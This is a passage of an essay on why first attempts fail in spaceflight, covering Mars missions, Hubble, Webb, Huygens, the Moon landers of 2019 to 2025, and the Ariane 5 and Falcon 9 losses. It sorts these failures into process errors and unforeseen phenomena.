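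Engineers knew about the false signals. According to JPL, the requirements for the whole lander prohibited using the sensor data until the last 12 metres of the descent, later changed to 40. This rule was missing from the more detailed document that the programmers worked from, so they may not have known about it, and nobody wrote a test for it. The computer read the sensors so early only as a precaution, because sudden changes in its workload had caused trouble on previous missions. One more line of code would have cleared the stored result, and engineers added that line to the next lander.

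Testing came close to exposing the problem. According to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), engineers corrected some wiring during testing but did not repeat the full leg-opening test. After the loss, they opened the legs of the next lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber. Both times, at least one false signal lasted long enough to have shut down the engines.

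After losing the orbiter, JPL asked more than 50 senior engineers to list everything that could go wrong with the lander, and their list included this failure, a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin described how the software worked and how the company had tested it, which satisfied the engineers, but the software did not work as described.

The cause remains uncertain because the lander sent no data during its descent. The project had left out the equipment for this to save money, since it would pay only for things that helped the lander reach the surface. JPL's board considered this defensible for one project but not for a series of Mars missions, because it left the builders of later landers with few clues. The board found six other plausible explanations, including a steep slope at the landing site and loss of control during the descent. However, an official told the reporter William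 Harwood that "had everything else worked perfectly, this one would have gotten us", and the tests of the legs suggest that the official was right.

Both spacecraft had very tight budgets. Developing and launching the two together cost about as much as Pathfinder alone, and some of the lander's staff worked 80 hours a week. Many important areas had only one engineer and no one to check their work. Graham Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that an independent review estimated that the missions were underfunded by about 30%. The reviewers also found that the two lost missions lacked the experienced managers and adequate margins that Pathfinder and Mars Global Surveyor had. These differences plausibly explain the losses, but the reviewers had only a handful of missions to compare and already knew which had failed.

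Deep Space 2, which travelled with the lander, skipped even more testing. Its two probes were meant to hit the ground at about 200 metres a second and keep working. The project planned to test a complete, powered probe in such an impact but dropped the test because of the schedule, and senior managers agreed. Neither probe ever made contact. Investigators found four plausible causes but could not choose among them.

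NASA cancelled the landing planned for 2001 but kept the lander. Engineers corrected the faults the investigators had identified and others they found themselves, and in 2008 the same machine, renamed Phoenix, landed near the Martian north pole. Its engines also fired in pulses, so the landing method had not been the problem.

### Mars Observer

NASA lost Mars Observer on 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators again had no data. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* explains that the spacecraft had switched off its transmitter to protect delicate parts from the shock of pressurising its fuel tanks. It should have switched the transmitter back on afterwards, but no signal came. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that a NASA panel considered 60 possible failures.

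The panel's best explanation was a leak past the check valves, which were meant to let gas into the tanks but keep propellant from flowing out. During the eleven-month flight, a little oxidiser (nitrogen tetroxide) could have seeped through them and condensed in the pipes. When the spacecraft pressurised its tanks, the gas would have pushed this oxidiser into the hydrazine fuel, which ignites on contact with it. The explosion would have burst the pipes, and the escaping propellant would have sent the spacecraft into a spin. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* places the explosion at an engine restart, but radio contact ended during pressurisation, days before the main engine was due to fire.

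NASA could not rehearse such a long flight on the ground, but it might have avoided depending on how the valves would behave at the end of one. According to Drew Ex Machina's *First Pictures* (2023), Mars Observer's propulsion system came from a satellite built to orbit the Earth, and its designers never intended it to wait months before being pressurised. AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* notes that the original plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. An anonymous engineer told the Los Angeles Times that nothing was wrong with the valves, which "were never intended to be operated that way".

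Early pressurisation might not have been safer, since eleven months at high pressure could also have caused leaks. But Mars Observer shows how a builder can misjudge what is new about a mission. The equipment was familiar and had worked in Earth orbit, so it was easy to overlook that NASA was using it in a new way.

### Viking and Curiosity

NASA's first landing on Mars succeeded even though engineers could not rehearse it from start to finish. Viking 1 landed on 20 July 1976, and its twin, Viking 2, followed in September. The air on Mars is about a hundredth as dense as the Earth's, so a parachute that works near the ground on Earth might not open properly on Mars. In 1972, engineers used balloons to carry full-size parachutes more than 30 kilometres above New Mexico, where the air is similarly thin. The parachutes opened at speeds ranging from below the speed of sound to well above it.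 NASA also had experience with landing radar and throttled engines from its Surveyor Moon landers.

Viking's controllers could postpone a landing because each lander stayed attached to an orbiter until they released it. They had planned to land Viking 1 on 4 July 1976, the 200th anniversary of American independence, but pictures from orbit showed that the chosen site was too rough, and they spent more than two weeks finding a better one. The Soviet landers of 1971 separated before they reached Mars, so controllers could not wait for a planet-wide dust storm to pass. Mars 2 crashed, and Mars 3 stopped transmitting less than two minutes after landing. Nobody knows whether the storm caused either failure.

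Viking was also expensive. *Irretrievability* puts the cost of the two missions at about $1 billion at the time, or $7 billion today. Part of that money paid for a second complete spacecraft, so NASA would have had another attempt if Viking 1 had crashed.

The Curiosity rover weighed about 900 kilograms, too much for airbags. Engineers designed a "sky crane", a stage with eight engines that would slow down above the ground, lower the rover on nylon cords, cut the cords and fly away. They could not test the full sequence on Earth, where gravity is more than two and a half times as strong as on Mars, so they tested it in parts. They opened the parachute in a very large wind tunnel, flew the radar on a helicopter and a fighter jet, and lowered a model of the rover onto different surfaces. They replaced the first heat shield material after it failed ground tests. They then used the test results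 to simulate thousands of landings on computers.

Curiosity landed safely in August 2012, and Perseverance used the same method in 2021. Both sent data throughout the descent, so if either had crashed, NASA would have had evidence about the cause.

Mars Polar Lander's engineers had also tested its parts separately. The legs opened, the sensors detected contact and the software responded to the sensors. The fault lay in how the three worked together, so testing each one alone could not reveal it. Curiosity's engineers had far more money and time to check such interactions, including two extra years after problems with the rover's motors delayed the launch.

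Curiosity landed successfully, but that doesn't prove that each of its tests accurately predicted performance on Mars. Its parachute may have had a smaller margin of safety than its designers believed. The wind tunnel could not reach supersonic speeds, so engineers relied largely on the Viking tests of 40 years earlier for that part of the descent. In 2014 and 2015 NASA tested even larger parachutes at supersonic speed high above the Pacific. Both tore apart, although ground tests had suggested they were strong enough. NASA then tested Perseverance's parachute at supersonic speed before using it on Mars.

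### Telescopes within reach and out of reach

Some first attempts go wrong but still succeed because somebody can repair the spacecraft. The best-known case is the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a misshapen main mirror. The company Perkin-Elmer had polished the mirror very precisely, but a lens in its main measuring device was 1.3 millimetres out of place. This error left the mirror too flat at the edge by about two thousandths of a millimetre, enough to blur every image. Two simpler instruments had shown a problem, but the company trusted the more precise one.

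Hubble orbited only about 600 kilometres above the Earth, and NASA had designed it so that astronauts could replace its instruments. A new camera was already under construction. Because the error in the mirror was regular, engineers could calculate it exactly and build the opposite error into the new camera. They also built a set of small mirrors to correct the light for other instruments. Astronauts installed the camera and the mirrors in December 1993, and Hubble's images became as sharp as its designers had intended.

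NASA could not do the same for the James Webb Space Telescope, which operates about 1.5 million kilometres away, four times as far as the Moon. Webb was too large to fit in its rocket fully open, so it had to unfold in space, including a sunshield the size of a tennis court. Engineers counted 344 single-point failures, which are parts or steps with no backup whose failure could end the mission. Most were involved in the unfolding. Thomas Young, who led a review of Webb in 2018, had also led the independent review of the 1999 Mars losses. He said then that "just one mistake can be catastrophic" even if thousands of functions work, according to SpaceNews.

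NASA launched the James Webb Space Telescope on Christmas Day 2021, and it unfolded within two weeks without a serious fault. Engineers had spent years practising the unfolding on the ground, where they found and fixed tears in the sunshield and loose fasteners. The telescope cost about $10 billion and launched more than a decade late, and few projects have the money or time for so much preparation.

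Astronauts could not reach Webb, but controllers on Earth commanded most steps of its deployment and could stop between them. When switches failed to confirm that the sunshield's cover had rolled back, the controllers paused and checked temperatures and other readings, which showed that it had. They also delayed tightening the sunshield while they studied Webb's power supply and warm motors. Motors can also move each of the main mirror's 18 segments and adjust its curve, so engineers could have corrected some errors of the kind that spoiled Hubble's first images.

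A Mars landing has no such pauses. Curiosity took about seven minutes to get from the top of the atmosphere to the ground, and its radio signals took about 14 minutes to reach Earth, so the descent was over before controllers learned that it had begun. Because of the same delay, descent data could have explained the loss of Mars Polar Lander but not prevented it, since only about a minute passed between the false signal and the point at which the engines would have stopped.

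### The fault in Huygens's radio link

An engineer went looking for faults in Huygens, ESA's probe to Saturn's moon Titan, and found one early enough that the team had years to fix it. Huygens launched in 1997 aboard NASA's Cassini orbiter. It was supposed to parachute through Titan's atmosphere while Cassini flew past, recorded the probe's signal and sent the data to Earth.

Cassini would approach Titan at more than five kilometres a second, so the Doppler effect would slightly compress the signal it received. The receiver's designers had allowed for the change in radio frequency, but not for the bits of data also arriving faster. The receiver would lose track of where one bit ended and the next began, and much of the data would be useless. Project managers had turned down a realistic test of the link before launch, partly because it would have meant taking equipment apart and recertifying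 it.

In February 2000 Boris Smeds, an ESA engineer, tested Cassini's receiver for Huygens in space. He had an antenna in California send Cassini a signal that imitated the one from Huygens, including the Doppler shift from its motion, and the receiver lost data. The setting responsible was built into the receiver's hardware, so no software update could change it.

Engineers delayed the release of the Huygens probe and changed Cassini's route so that it would pass Titan at about 60,000 kilometres instead of 1,200. Cassini would then approach the probe from the side and more slowly, which would distort the signal less. Huygens landed on 14 January 2005, and Cassini received its data clearly on one of two radio channels. Cassini recorded nothing on the other because the commands sent to it had left out the one to switch on that channel's receiver, and about half of the pictures were lost.

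Smeds's test worked because it reproduced the speed, the only condition that mattered, without needing Titan or even the probe. It also came early enough. If engineers had first seen the distorted signal during the descent, Cassini could not have changed course, and Huygens's batteries would have lasted only a few hours.

### When the fault is in the repair channel

Radio commands can fix a fault only if the spacecraft can still receive and carry them out. In 1982, Viking 1's controllers cut off contact by sending a battery update that overwrote the software for pointing the antenna. They tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing and sent commands accordingly, but could not restore contact. *Irretrievability* compares a repair channel to an aeroplane's wings, which hold up its weight but do not remove it. The probe is physically out of reach even while the channel works, so engineers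 cannot repair it once the channel fails.

Viking 1 was eventually lost, but it is a poor example of a failed first attempt because the lander had lasted more than six years, and NASA had planned for only 90 days. The Soviet Union's Phobos 1 is a closer example. In 1988, two months into the probe's flight to Mars, controllers sent a faulty command that switched off the thrusters holding it in position. Its solar panels turned away from the Sun, its batteries ran down, and it could no longer receive a correction.

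A backup antenna can save a mission when the main one fails. When the main antenna on NASA's Galileo probe failed to open fully in 1991, controllers could still send commands through a small backup antenna, although it returned data thousands of times more slowly. They used it to load new software that compressed the data, and Galileo achieved about 70% of its scientific goals at Jupiter.

Engineers can also program a spacecraft to restore its command link by itself. Mars Polar Lander had a timer for this purpose. If no command arrived for a set period, the computer was supposed to switch to the spare receiver. While investigating the lander's loss, JPL discovered that the timer would not have triggered the switch if the main receiver had failed during the descent. The lander would then have been unable to receive commands until a separate program ran a few days later. Engineers had tested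 the timer before launch, but each time they first sent the simulated lander a command after touchdown, which a lander with a broken receiver could not have received.

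## Moon landings by newcomers, 2019 to 2025

Seven organisations made their first attempt to land on the Moon between 2019 and 2025. Only the Texas company Firefly landed without serious trouble, in March 2025. Japan's space agency, JAXA, and the Houston company Intuitive Machines got their landers to the surface in one piece, but both tipped over. The Israeli non-profit SpaceIL, the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), the Japanese company ispace and Pittsburgh's Astrobotic all failed.

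One clean landing in seven is a success rate of 14%, with a 95% range of about 2% to 50%. Counting the two tipped landers as successes raises the rate to 43%. New rocket builders have a similar record, succeeding on 28% of their debuts since 2010. The newcomers to the Moon could draw on plenty of earlier work, since the Soviet Union made the first soft landing there in 1966.

### What a descent demands

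A lander in low lunar orbit moves at about 1.7 kilometres a second. As jatan.space's *Chandrayaan 2's landing failure and the road ahead* points out, the Moon has no atmosphere to slow it down, so the engines have to do all the braking. Controllers can postpone the descent, but once braking is well under way, an uncrewed lander does not have the fuel to return to orbit and try again.

*Real-Time Retargeting Using Controllability Boundary for Chandrayaan-3 Lunar Landing* (Kumar, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) describes the descent of India's second lander. The lander started braking at an altitude of 30 kilometres and had lost most of its speed by 7.4 kilometres. There it held its orientation for ten seconds so that its sensors could take readings. It then steered to a point 800 metres above the landing site, hovered for 12 seconds, and descended to 150 metres, where it could hover for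 up to 22 seconds while it used a camera to look for a safe spot.

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so controllers can follow a landing almost live. They cannot steer it, because near the ground a lander may need several corrections a second. Chandrayaan-3's onboard computer took over at an altitude of about 30 kilometres, according to Rallapalli, Kumar and colleagues (2026) in *Decoupled Thrust-Axis Attitude Control Using Quaternions for Chandrayaan-3 Lunar Landing Mission*.

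The computer estimates the lander's position by adding up the accelerations it measures, so small errors grow with time. An altimeter, which bounces a laser or radar beam off the ground, corrects these errors. But the ground can rise or fall by kilometres as the lander passes over it, so a sudden jump in the reading could mean a cliff or a broken altimeter.

Commands from Earth can also do harm. About 14 kilometres above the Moon, an acceleration sensor failed on SpaceIL's lander, Beresheet. According to Halon, in the Jerusalem Post, this was the sensor's first fault in a seven-week flight. Controllers sent a command to correct it. The Times of Israel's *5-6 attempts to restart Israeli moon lander's engine failed, investigation finds* (2019) reported that the command made the computer restart, which shut down the main engine, and that the computer tried five or six times to turn the engine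 back on. The engine restarted too late, and contact ended 150 metres above the surface, with Beresheet still moving at 500 kilometres an hour. SpaceIL gave this account six days after the crash, when it did not yet know why the sensor had failed.

### Every attempt since 2013

The table includes every attempt since China's first landing except that of OMOTENASHI, a very small Japanese probe. The causes are those the operators gave.

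| Date | Lander | Operator and attempt | Result | Main cause of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Chang'e 3 | China, first | Success | – |
| January 2019 | Chang'e 4 | China, second | Success | – |
| April 2019 | Beresheet | SpaceIL, first | Crashed | Computer restart stopped the engine |
| September 2019 | Chandrayaan-2 | ISRO, first | Crashed | Excess thrust and limits in the software |
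| December 2020 | Chang'e 5 | China, third | Success | – |
| April 2023 | Hakuto-R 1 | ispace, first | Crashed | Software rejected a correct altitude |
| August 2023 | Luna 25 | Russia, first since 1976 | Crashed before descent | Engine fired for too long |
| August 2023 | Chandrayaan-3 | ISRO, second | Success | – |
| January 2024 | Peregrine | Astrobotic, first | Never reached the Moon | Valve fault and propellant leak |
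| January 2024 | SLIM | JAXA, first | Landed, tipped over | Lost an engine nozzle |
| February 2024 | IM-1 | Intuitive Machines, first | Landed, tipped over | Laser altimeter could not fire |
| June 2024 | Chang'e 6 | China, fourth | Success | – |
| March 2025 | Blue Ghost 1 | Firefly, first | Success | – |
| March 2025 | IM-2 | Intuitive Machines, second | Landed, tipped over | Inaccurate altimeter readings |
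| June 2025 | Hakuto-R 2 | ispace, second | Crashed | Altimeter worked too late |

Six of the 15 attempts were clean successes (40%), and nine landers reached the surface intact (60%). All four of China's attempts were clean successes, compared with two of the 11 by everyone else. The probability of China having so large a lead by chance alone is about one in 90. If the landers that tipped over count as successes, the probability rises to about one in 11.

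Landing on the Moon was no easier during the space race. SpaceNews reported in September 2023 that Jonathan McDowell had counted 53 attempts, of which 23 (43%) put a lander on the surface intact. The success rate was almost the same from 1962 to 1976 (19 of 44) as from 2013 onwards (4 of 9). Without the Apollo landings, the early rate was about a third.

### Attempts that ended before the descent

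The failures include two spacecraft that never began a landing. One of them, Peregrine, started leaking propellant a few hours after launch. Townhall's *Pittsburgh's Moon Shot* (2026) reports that the leak ended any chance of a landing. Astrobotic's investigators later concluded that a valve had failed to close properly, letting high-pressure helium into the oxidiser tank until the tank burst.

Luna 25 reached lunar orbit, but its engine fired for 127 seconds instead of 84 during a manoeuvre to lower that orbit, and the spacecraft hit the Moon. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, later said that the computer had probably failed to switch on the accelerometers it needed to stop the engine at the right time. Leaving out Peregrine and Luna 25 gives 6 clean successes in 13 descents (46%), with three landers tipped over and four destroyed. This rate is the better measure of how hard the descent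 itself is. A rate that includes both missions is more useful to someone deciding whether to put an instrument on a lander, because the instrument is lost whether the mission fails before or during the descent.

OMOTENASHI is harder to classify. JAXA sent this 13-kilogram spacecraft towards the Moon with Artemis I in November 2022, carrying a tiny lander that would have hit the surface hard. After release, it was spinning with its solar cells facing away from the Sun, and JAXA gave up on the landing within a week. McDowell's figure of nine attempts since 2013 seems to include OMOTENASHI, since there were only eight others. If it counts as a first attempt, SLIM was JAXA's second, and the seven newcomers' first attempts resulted in one clean landing, one tipped lander and five failures.

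### ispace's two crashes

Hakuto-R 1 descended as planned in April 2023 until it passed over the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about three kilometres. The altimeter registered the change correctly, according to jatan.space's *Moon Monday #129*, but its reading now differed greatly from the computer's own estimate. The software had a filter that rejected such readings in case the altimeter was broken, so the computer ignored the altimeter from then on.

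When the computer's altitude estimate reached zero, the lander was still about five kilometres up. It kept descending at less than a metre a second until it ran out of fuel. A fall from that height takes about 80 seconds and ends at more than 120 metres a second.

The filter would have been harmless over flat ground. ispace (2023) said it had changed the landing site after the main design review in February 2021, and that its simulations did not properly cover the terrain on the new route. The company's technology chief, Ryo Ujiie, defended the change to SpaceNews, saying it met customers' needs. That was a good reason to move the site, but not to skip simulating the new approach properly. Mars Polar Lander's engineers had similarly corrected its wiring without repeating the full test of its legs.

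ispace corrected the software for its second attempt, in June 2025, but this time the altimeter was at fault. It gave no altitude until the lander was less than 800 metres (half a mile) above the ground, according to Sookdeo's *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder* (2025). Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reported that the lander was still falling at 42 metres a second when its signal stopped at 193 metres.

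ispace (2025) ruled out the software, the engines and a wrongly installed altimeter. It concluded that the instrument had probably deteriorated in flight or had never worked as well as expected. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) noted that engineers had narrowed the fault down to four possible factors but could not say which was responsible. The company planned to spend up to 1.5 billion yen (about $10 million) more on sensors and tests for its next two landers, and to bring in outside reviewers.

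### Intuitive Machines' two tipped landers

Intuitive Machines also had altimeter trouble twice. Nobody released a safety switch on IM-1's laser altimeter before the February 2024 launch, so the laser could not fire. Controllers found out only after the lander reached lunar orbit, when they tried to use the laser to check its path. They postponed the landing by one orbit and sent up new software to let the computer use an experimental NASA sensor instead, but a mistake in the software kept the computer from using the sensor's readings.

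IM-1 therefore descended without an altimeter, relying on its cameras and acceleration measurements. It landed too fast and with some sideways motion, broke a leg and fell over, but it worked for about a week.

On IM-2 the laser fired, but the company later said that noise and distortion in the signal had made the readings inaccurate. The lander was aiming for a site even closer to the south pole, where the Sun is always low and long shadows made it harder for the cameras to recognise craters. IM-2 ended up on its side in a crater and worked for less than a day. The company planned to put several different kinds of altimeter on its third lander.

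Both landers were more than four metres tall, and many people blamed their shape. The company replied that most of the weight was near the bottom. Firefly's Blue Ghost 1 was about half as tall, which made it steadier, and it landed on a flat plain, which made its task easier. One success is not enough to show how much each advantage contributed.

### How India fixed its lander

ISRO lost its first lander in September 2019. According to K. Sivan, a former head of the agency, in Science Chronicle's *What helped Vikram lander to soft-land on the moon* (2025), the trouble started when the engines produced more than the planned half thrust while the lander was supposed to hold its orientation. The guidance system was not designed for such a large difference and ordered full thrust, which left the lander far from its planned height and speed. The lander then had to turn sharply to correct its path,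 but the software limited how fast it could turn, and it hit the ground before it finished.

Sivan's successor, S. Somanath, also blames the excess thrust and the limit on turning, but he gives a different third cause. In Rediff's *ISRO opts for 'failure-based' design for Chandrayaan-3* (2023), he says the target area was only 500 metres square, so the lander, already close to the ground, sped up to reach it. The two accounts are compatible, because a small target makes every error in guidance more serious. Sivan says the landing would have succeeded if any one of his three errors had not occurred.

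ISRO had no wreckage to examine. In a 2025 talk described in NYU Tandon's *When all the windows align*, Somanath said that engineers came to understand the failure through years of simulations.

Engineers corrected the three faults and made the next lander more tolerant of faults in general. They enlarged the target area nearly 40-fold, to about 4 by 2.4 kilometres. They added fuel, sensors and solar panels, and strengthened the legs to survive touchdown at 3 metres a second instead of 2, which means absorbing more than twice as much energy. They tested the lander with helicopters and cranes, and built new simulators to study what would happen when parts failed.

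Engineers also gave the computer a way to change its destination. Kumar and colleagues explain that the engineers simulated many descents beforehand to find which combinations of position and speed would let the lander reach its target, then reduced the result to a simple mathematical boundary. If the lander was outside this boundary during the descent, the computer could quickly choose another site within reach, so engines that were slightly too strong would not have to cause a crash.

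Chandrayaan-3 landed on 23 August 2023. It carried about 250 kilograms of extra equipment, which ISRO had room for because this mission, unlike the first attempt, did not carry a new orbiter.

ispace made fewer changes between its two attempts. After the first crash, it said that it could use the same model of lander again "without the need for any major modifications". ISRO took almost four years between attempts, ispace just over two and Intuitive Machines just over one. With only three cases, this may be a coincidence, but ISRO's approach makes sense. Correcting the software could not protect ispace from a bad altimeter, whereas extra fuel, stronger legs and a larger target help with many different faults.

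### Why earlier experience helped so little

The space race left less expertise than it might seem. McDowell found that the first 14 attempts all failed, which means that 19 of the next 30 succeeded. The Soviet Union and the United States improved largely by trying repeatedly, which most newcomers cannot afford. In jatan.space's *We're building future technologies for the Moon without closing missed milestones*, the Open Lunar Foundation, a non-profit, says that many organisations now make one or two attempts each, where one agency might once have made seven, and that they often keep what they learn to themselves.

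Much of the published work is also about machines other than cheap landers with few backups. Engineers at TeamIndus, an Indian company that competed for the Google Lunar X Prize, complained in *Overview of Guidance, Navigation and Control System of the TeamIndus lunar lander* (2019) that there was too little literature on such landers.

More sharing would help, but it would probably not have prevented most of these failures. Intuitive Machines could not have learned about the problem with its safety switch from a book about NASA's Surveyor landers, nor could ISRO have learned about the problem with its engines' thrust. Builders have to find such faults by testing their own machines, which takes time and money. Russia had Soviet experience to draw on, but almost half a century had passed since Luna 24 landed in 1976, and few of the people who built it can still have been working.

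Small budgets make thorough testing harder. Each extra kilogram of fuel on a commercial lander displaces cargo worth an estimated several hundred thousand dollars at least, according to jatan.space, so companies carry little spare fuel. Masten Space Systems won a NASA contract in 2020 and went bankrupt two years later, before flying the mission. Budgets don't fully explain the outcomes, though. Beresheet crashed with a budget of $100 million, while Chandrayaan-3 landed at a cost of roughly $75 million, partly reflecting lower wages in India.

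China prepared more gradually and landed on its first attempt in 2013. It sent orbiters in 2007 and 2010, and the second photographed the planned landing area in detail. Chang'e 3 hovered at about 100 metres to look for obstacles, then landed on a flat lava plain. China had also built a backup, which later flew as Chang'e 4. Sending orbiters first cannot be the only reason for the success, because India and Japan had done so too. Steady government funding and a single team that kept building landers probably mattered as well. Luck may have helped with the first landing, but four successes in a row would happen only one time in 16 if each had a 50% chance.

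### NASA's "shots on goal"

NASA expected some of its commercial landings to fail. Its Commercial Lunar Payload Services (CLPS) programme began in 2018 and pays companies to deliver equipment to the Moon in landers that they own and operate. Officials described their approach as "shots on goal", meaning that they did not expect every attempt to succeed. Joel Kearns, a senior NASA official, said that the agency deliberately supervised these companies less than usual, according to The Space Review's *The Moon is harsh on missteps*. Another official, Sandra Connelly, said in 2023 that NASA expected about half of the missions to succeed.

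Four landers have flown under NASA's Commercial Lunar Payload Services program, and only Blue Ghost 1 fully succeeded. NASA's estimate of a 50% chance of success per mission may still be right, because at that rate four missions would produce one success or none about 31% of the time.

The policy works for cheap instruments that scientists can replace, but NASA never fully applied it to VIPER, a rover that cost an estimated $433 million. In 2022 NASA delayed the rover's launch by a year and paid Astrobotic another $67.8 million to test Griffin, the lander due to carry the rover. NASA later took VIPER off Griffin.

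NASA revised the policy in 2026 because it now wants to build a base near the Moon's south pole, and the base will depend on what the landers deliver. In March, Carlos García-Galán, who manages the project, said the aim was "shots on goal and win the game" (Foust, *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, 2026). He planned nine landings in 2027 and ten in 2028. By October, NASA's head of science was describing 2027 as a year to "ramp up".

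On 7 November NASA chose eight companies to compete for new delivery contracts worth up to $10 billion in total. They include Intuitive Machines, ispace's American subsidiary and Voyager Technologies, which bought Astrobotic in July. Of the eight, only Firefly has made a clean robotic landing on the Moon. NASA will pay Blue Origin $94 million to deliver a nuclear-powered rover called PROMISE, and the company could earn another $140 million depending on its performance. The company's lander, Blue Moon Mark 1, has not flown yet.

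By late October 2026, nobody had attempted a Moon landing that year. China called off the launch of Chang'e 7 hours before liftoff in August and postponed it until at least 2027. Firefly's and Intuitive Machines' next landers were late, and the explosion of a New Glenn rocket had grounded Blue Moon.

Griffin will probably launch first. Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) describes how engineers shook it, exposed it to sound of up to 153 decibels, and heated and cooled it in a vacuum chamber for about two weeks. These tests imitate the launch and the conditions of space, but not the descent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half century after Apollo, L.A.'s space economy is getting a boost* (2026), Griffin now carries a $50 million rover built by Astrolab and should reach the Moon in January 2027.

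## Process errors and unforeseen phenomena as causes of failure

Most of the Moon landers lost since 2019 failed for ordinary reasons, such as a software filter that rejected a correct altitude reading or a valve that did not close. Few failed because of physics that nobody understood. Whether this is typical matters for other first attempts, because careful checking can catch a mistake but is less likely to catch an effect that nobody has thought to look for.

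### A rule for sorting causes

A process error caused a loss if the builders, or others in the field, already had the knowledge that would have prevented it. For different people to classify a loss the same way, they need to find this knowledge in a record from before the loss, such as a specification, a test result or a standard procedure. If nobody had the knowledge because the effect was new, an unforeseen phenomenon caused the loss.

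Some losses are not clearly process errors or unforeseen phenomena. Engineers may know about several effects separately but not realise that they will act together in a new system. The loss is due to an unexpected combination if no test commonly used at the time would have revealed the interaction. If the builders skipped such a test, the loss is due to a process error.

The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter is easy to classify as a process error, since the specification stated the right units. Mars Observer is harder to classify because engineers knew that valves can leak but apparently had not considered what months of slow leakage could do.

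### Ariane 5's first flight

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first launch sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4.

Ariane 5 had two identical units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and one backup. Part of their software aligned them before launch. Its results meant nothing after liftoff, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this feature had let controllers resume an interrupted countdown without a new alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but engineers left it in, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

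The alignment software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after liftoff the number became too large. The backup unit shut down, and the active one followed about a twentieth of a second later. Both units ran the same software and failed for the same reason, so the backup did not help as it would have if one unit had broken at random.

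The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply, and the force of the air tore it apart.

Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that the values either could not grow too large or had plenty of margin. The board found no sign that anyone had checked this reasoning against flight data. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

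Engineers could have exposed the fault on the ground by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals for the planned flight. They had also intended to include the real units in simulations of the whole control system, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead.

This was a process error by the rule above, because the engineers knew about this type of error, had the trajectory and could have run the test. The rule applies even though one could call the failure an unexpected combination of software that suited Ariane 4 and an Ariane 5 trajectory that had nothing wrong with it.

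### The Falcon 9 explosion of 2016

SpaceX lost a Falcon 9 on the launch pad on 1 September 2016, while fuelling it for a static firing. The second stage was lost 93 milliseconds after the first abnormal reading. SpaceX concluded in *SpaceX Anomaly Update 2 January 2017* (SpaceRef, 2017) that one of three helium vessels inside the stage's liquid oxygen tank had failed.

Each vessel had an aluminium liner wrapped in carbon fibre. Investigators found that the liners of recovered vessels had buckled, leaving gaps under the wrapping where liquid oxygen could collect. When helium filled the vessel, the pressure could trap the oxygen, and a breaking fibre or friction could then ignite it. The helium was also cold enough to freeze the oxygen, which made both trapping and ignition more likely.

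SpaceX did not explain why the liners buckled. An expert interviewed in the Planetary Society's *SpaceX is ready to fly rockets again* (2017) suggested that the aluminium had shrunk more than expected relative to the carbon fibre, because the two materials respond very differently to cold.

SpaceX had changed how it fuelled the rocket, although the vessels were not new. Spaceflight101's *SpaceX resorts to ‘Creative’ Testing in Falcon 9 Explosion Investigation* explains that crews had loaded an earlier version of the rocket with warmer oxygen, starting more than three hours before launch. This gave the vessels time to cool fully before the crews pressurised them. CompositesWorld noted that a new procedure in 2016 allowed SpaceX to use even colder, denser oxygen.

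Elon Musk said that the problem had "never been encountered before in the history of rocketry", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX says failure of helium storage tank caused September rocket explosion* (2017). That may be true of the exact way the rocket was lost, but engineers already knew that metals shrink in the cold, that oxygen freezes at −219°C and that carbon fibre can burn in oxygen. The explosion therefore looks like an unexpected combination of known effects. On a stricter view, it could be called a process error because SpaceX should have tested the new procedure more thoroughly. The answer depends on whether reasonable tests would have revealed the trapped oxygen, and SpaceX's statement does not settle that.

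### The Firefly stage lost in 2025

On 29 September 2025 the first stage of Firefly's seventh Alpha rocket exploded on a test stand in Texas. Firefly was running an acceptance test to check the finished stage for faults before shipping it to California for a final static firing, according to Spaceflight Now's *Ground testing anomaly destroys Firefly Aerospace’s Alpha booster intended for next flight* (2025).

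Firefly Aerospace's *FLTA007 Stairway to Seven* (2026) attributes combustion in one of the first stage's engines to a minute amount of hydrocarbon contamination left by a mistake during assembly. Hydrocarbons such as oil and grease ignite easily in pure oxygen, so engineers clean oxygen equipment carefully. The company increased its inspections, added automatic shutdowns and stopped work for a day to review its procedures. It used another first stage from the production line for the seventh flight.

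On this account, the loss was clearly a process error, but the account comes only from Firefly, which did not say what the contaminant was or how it got in. Firefly had a reason to prefer this explanation, because a design flaw would have affected every Alpha it had built. SpaceX had a different incentive, because a company looks less careless if its accident has no precedent. Either explanation may be correct, but a builder's own label is weak evidence of what kind of failure occurred.

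### Studies of many failures

In *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (2017), NASA engineers Go, Lawrence and colleagues examined all 795 American orbital launches from 1980 to 2015 and found 52 in which the rocket damaged its payload or failed to deliver it properly.

| Class | Share of the 52 failures | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 48% | Errors in manufacturing, assembly, inspection, repair and software |
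| Design | 35% | Design flaws, including physical conditions that engineers had not understood |
| Unknown | 11% | Cases where investigators found no cause or no report was available |
| Weather | 6% | Failures brought on by weather |

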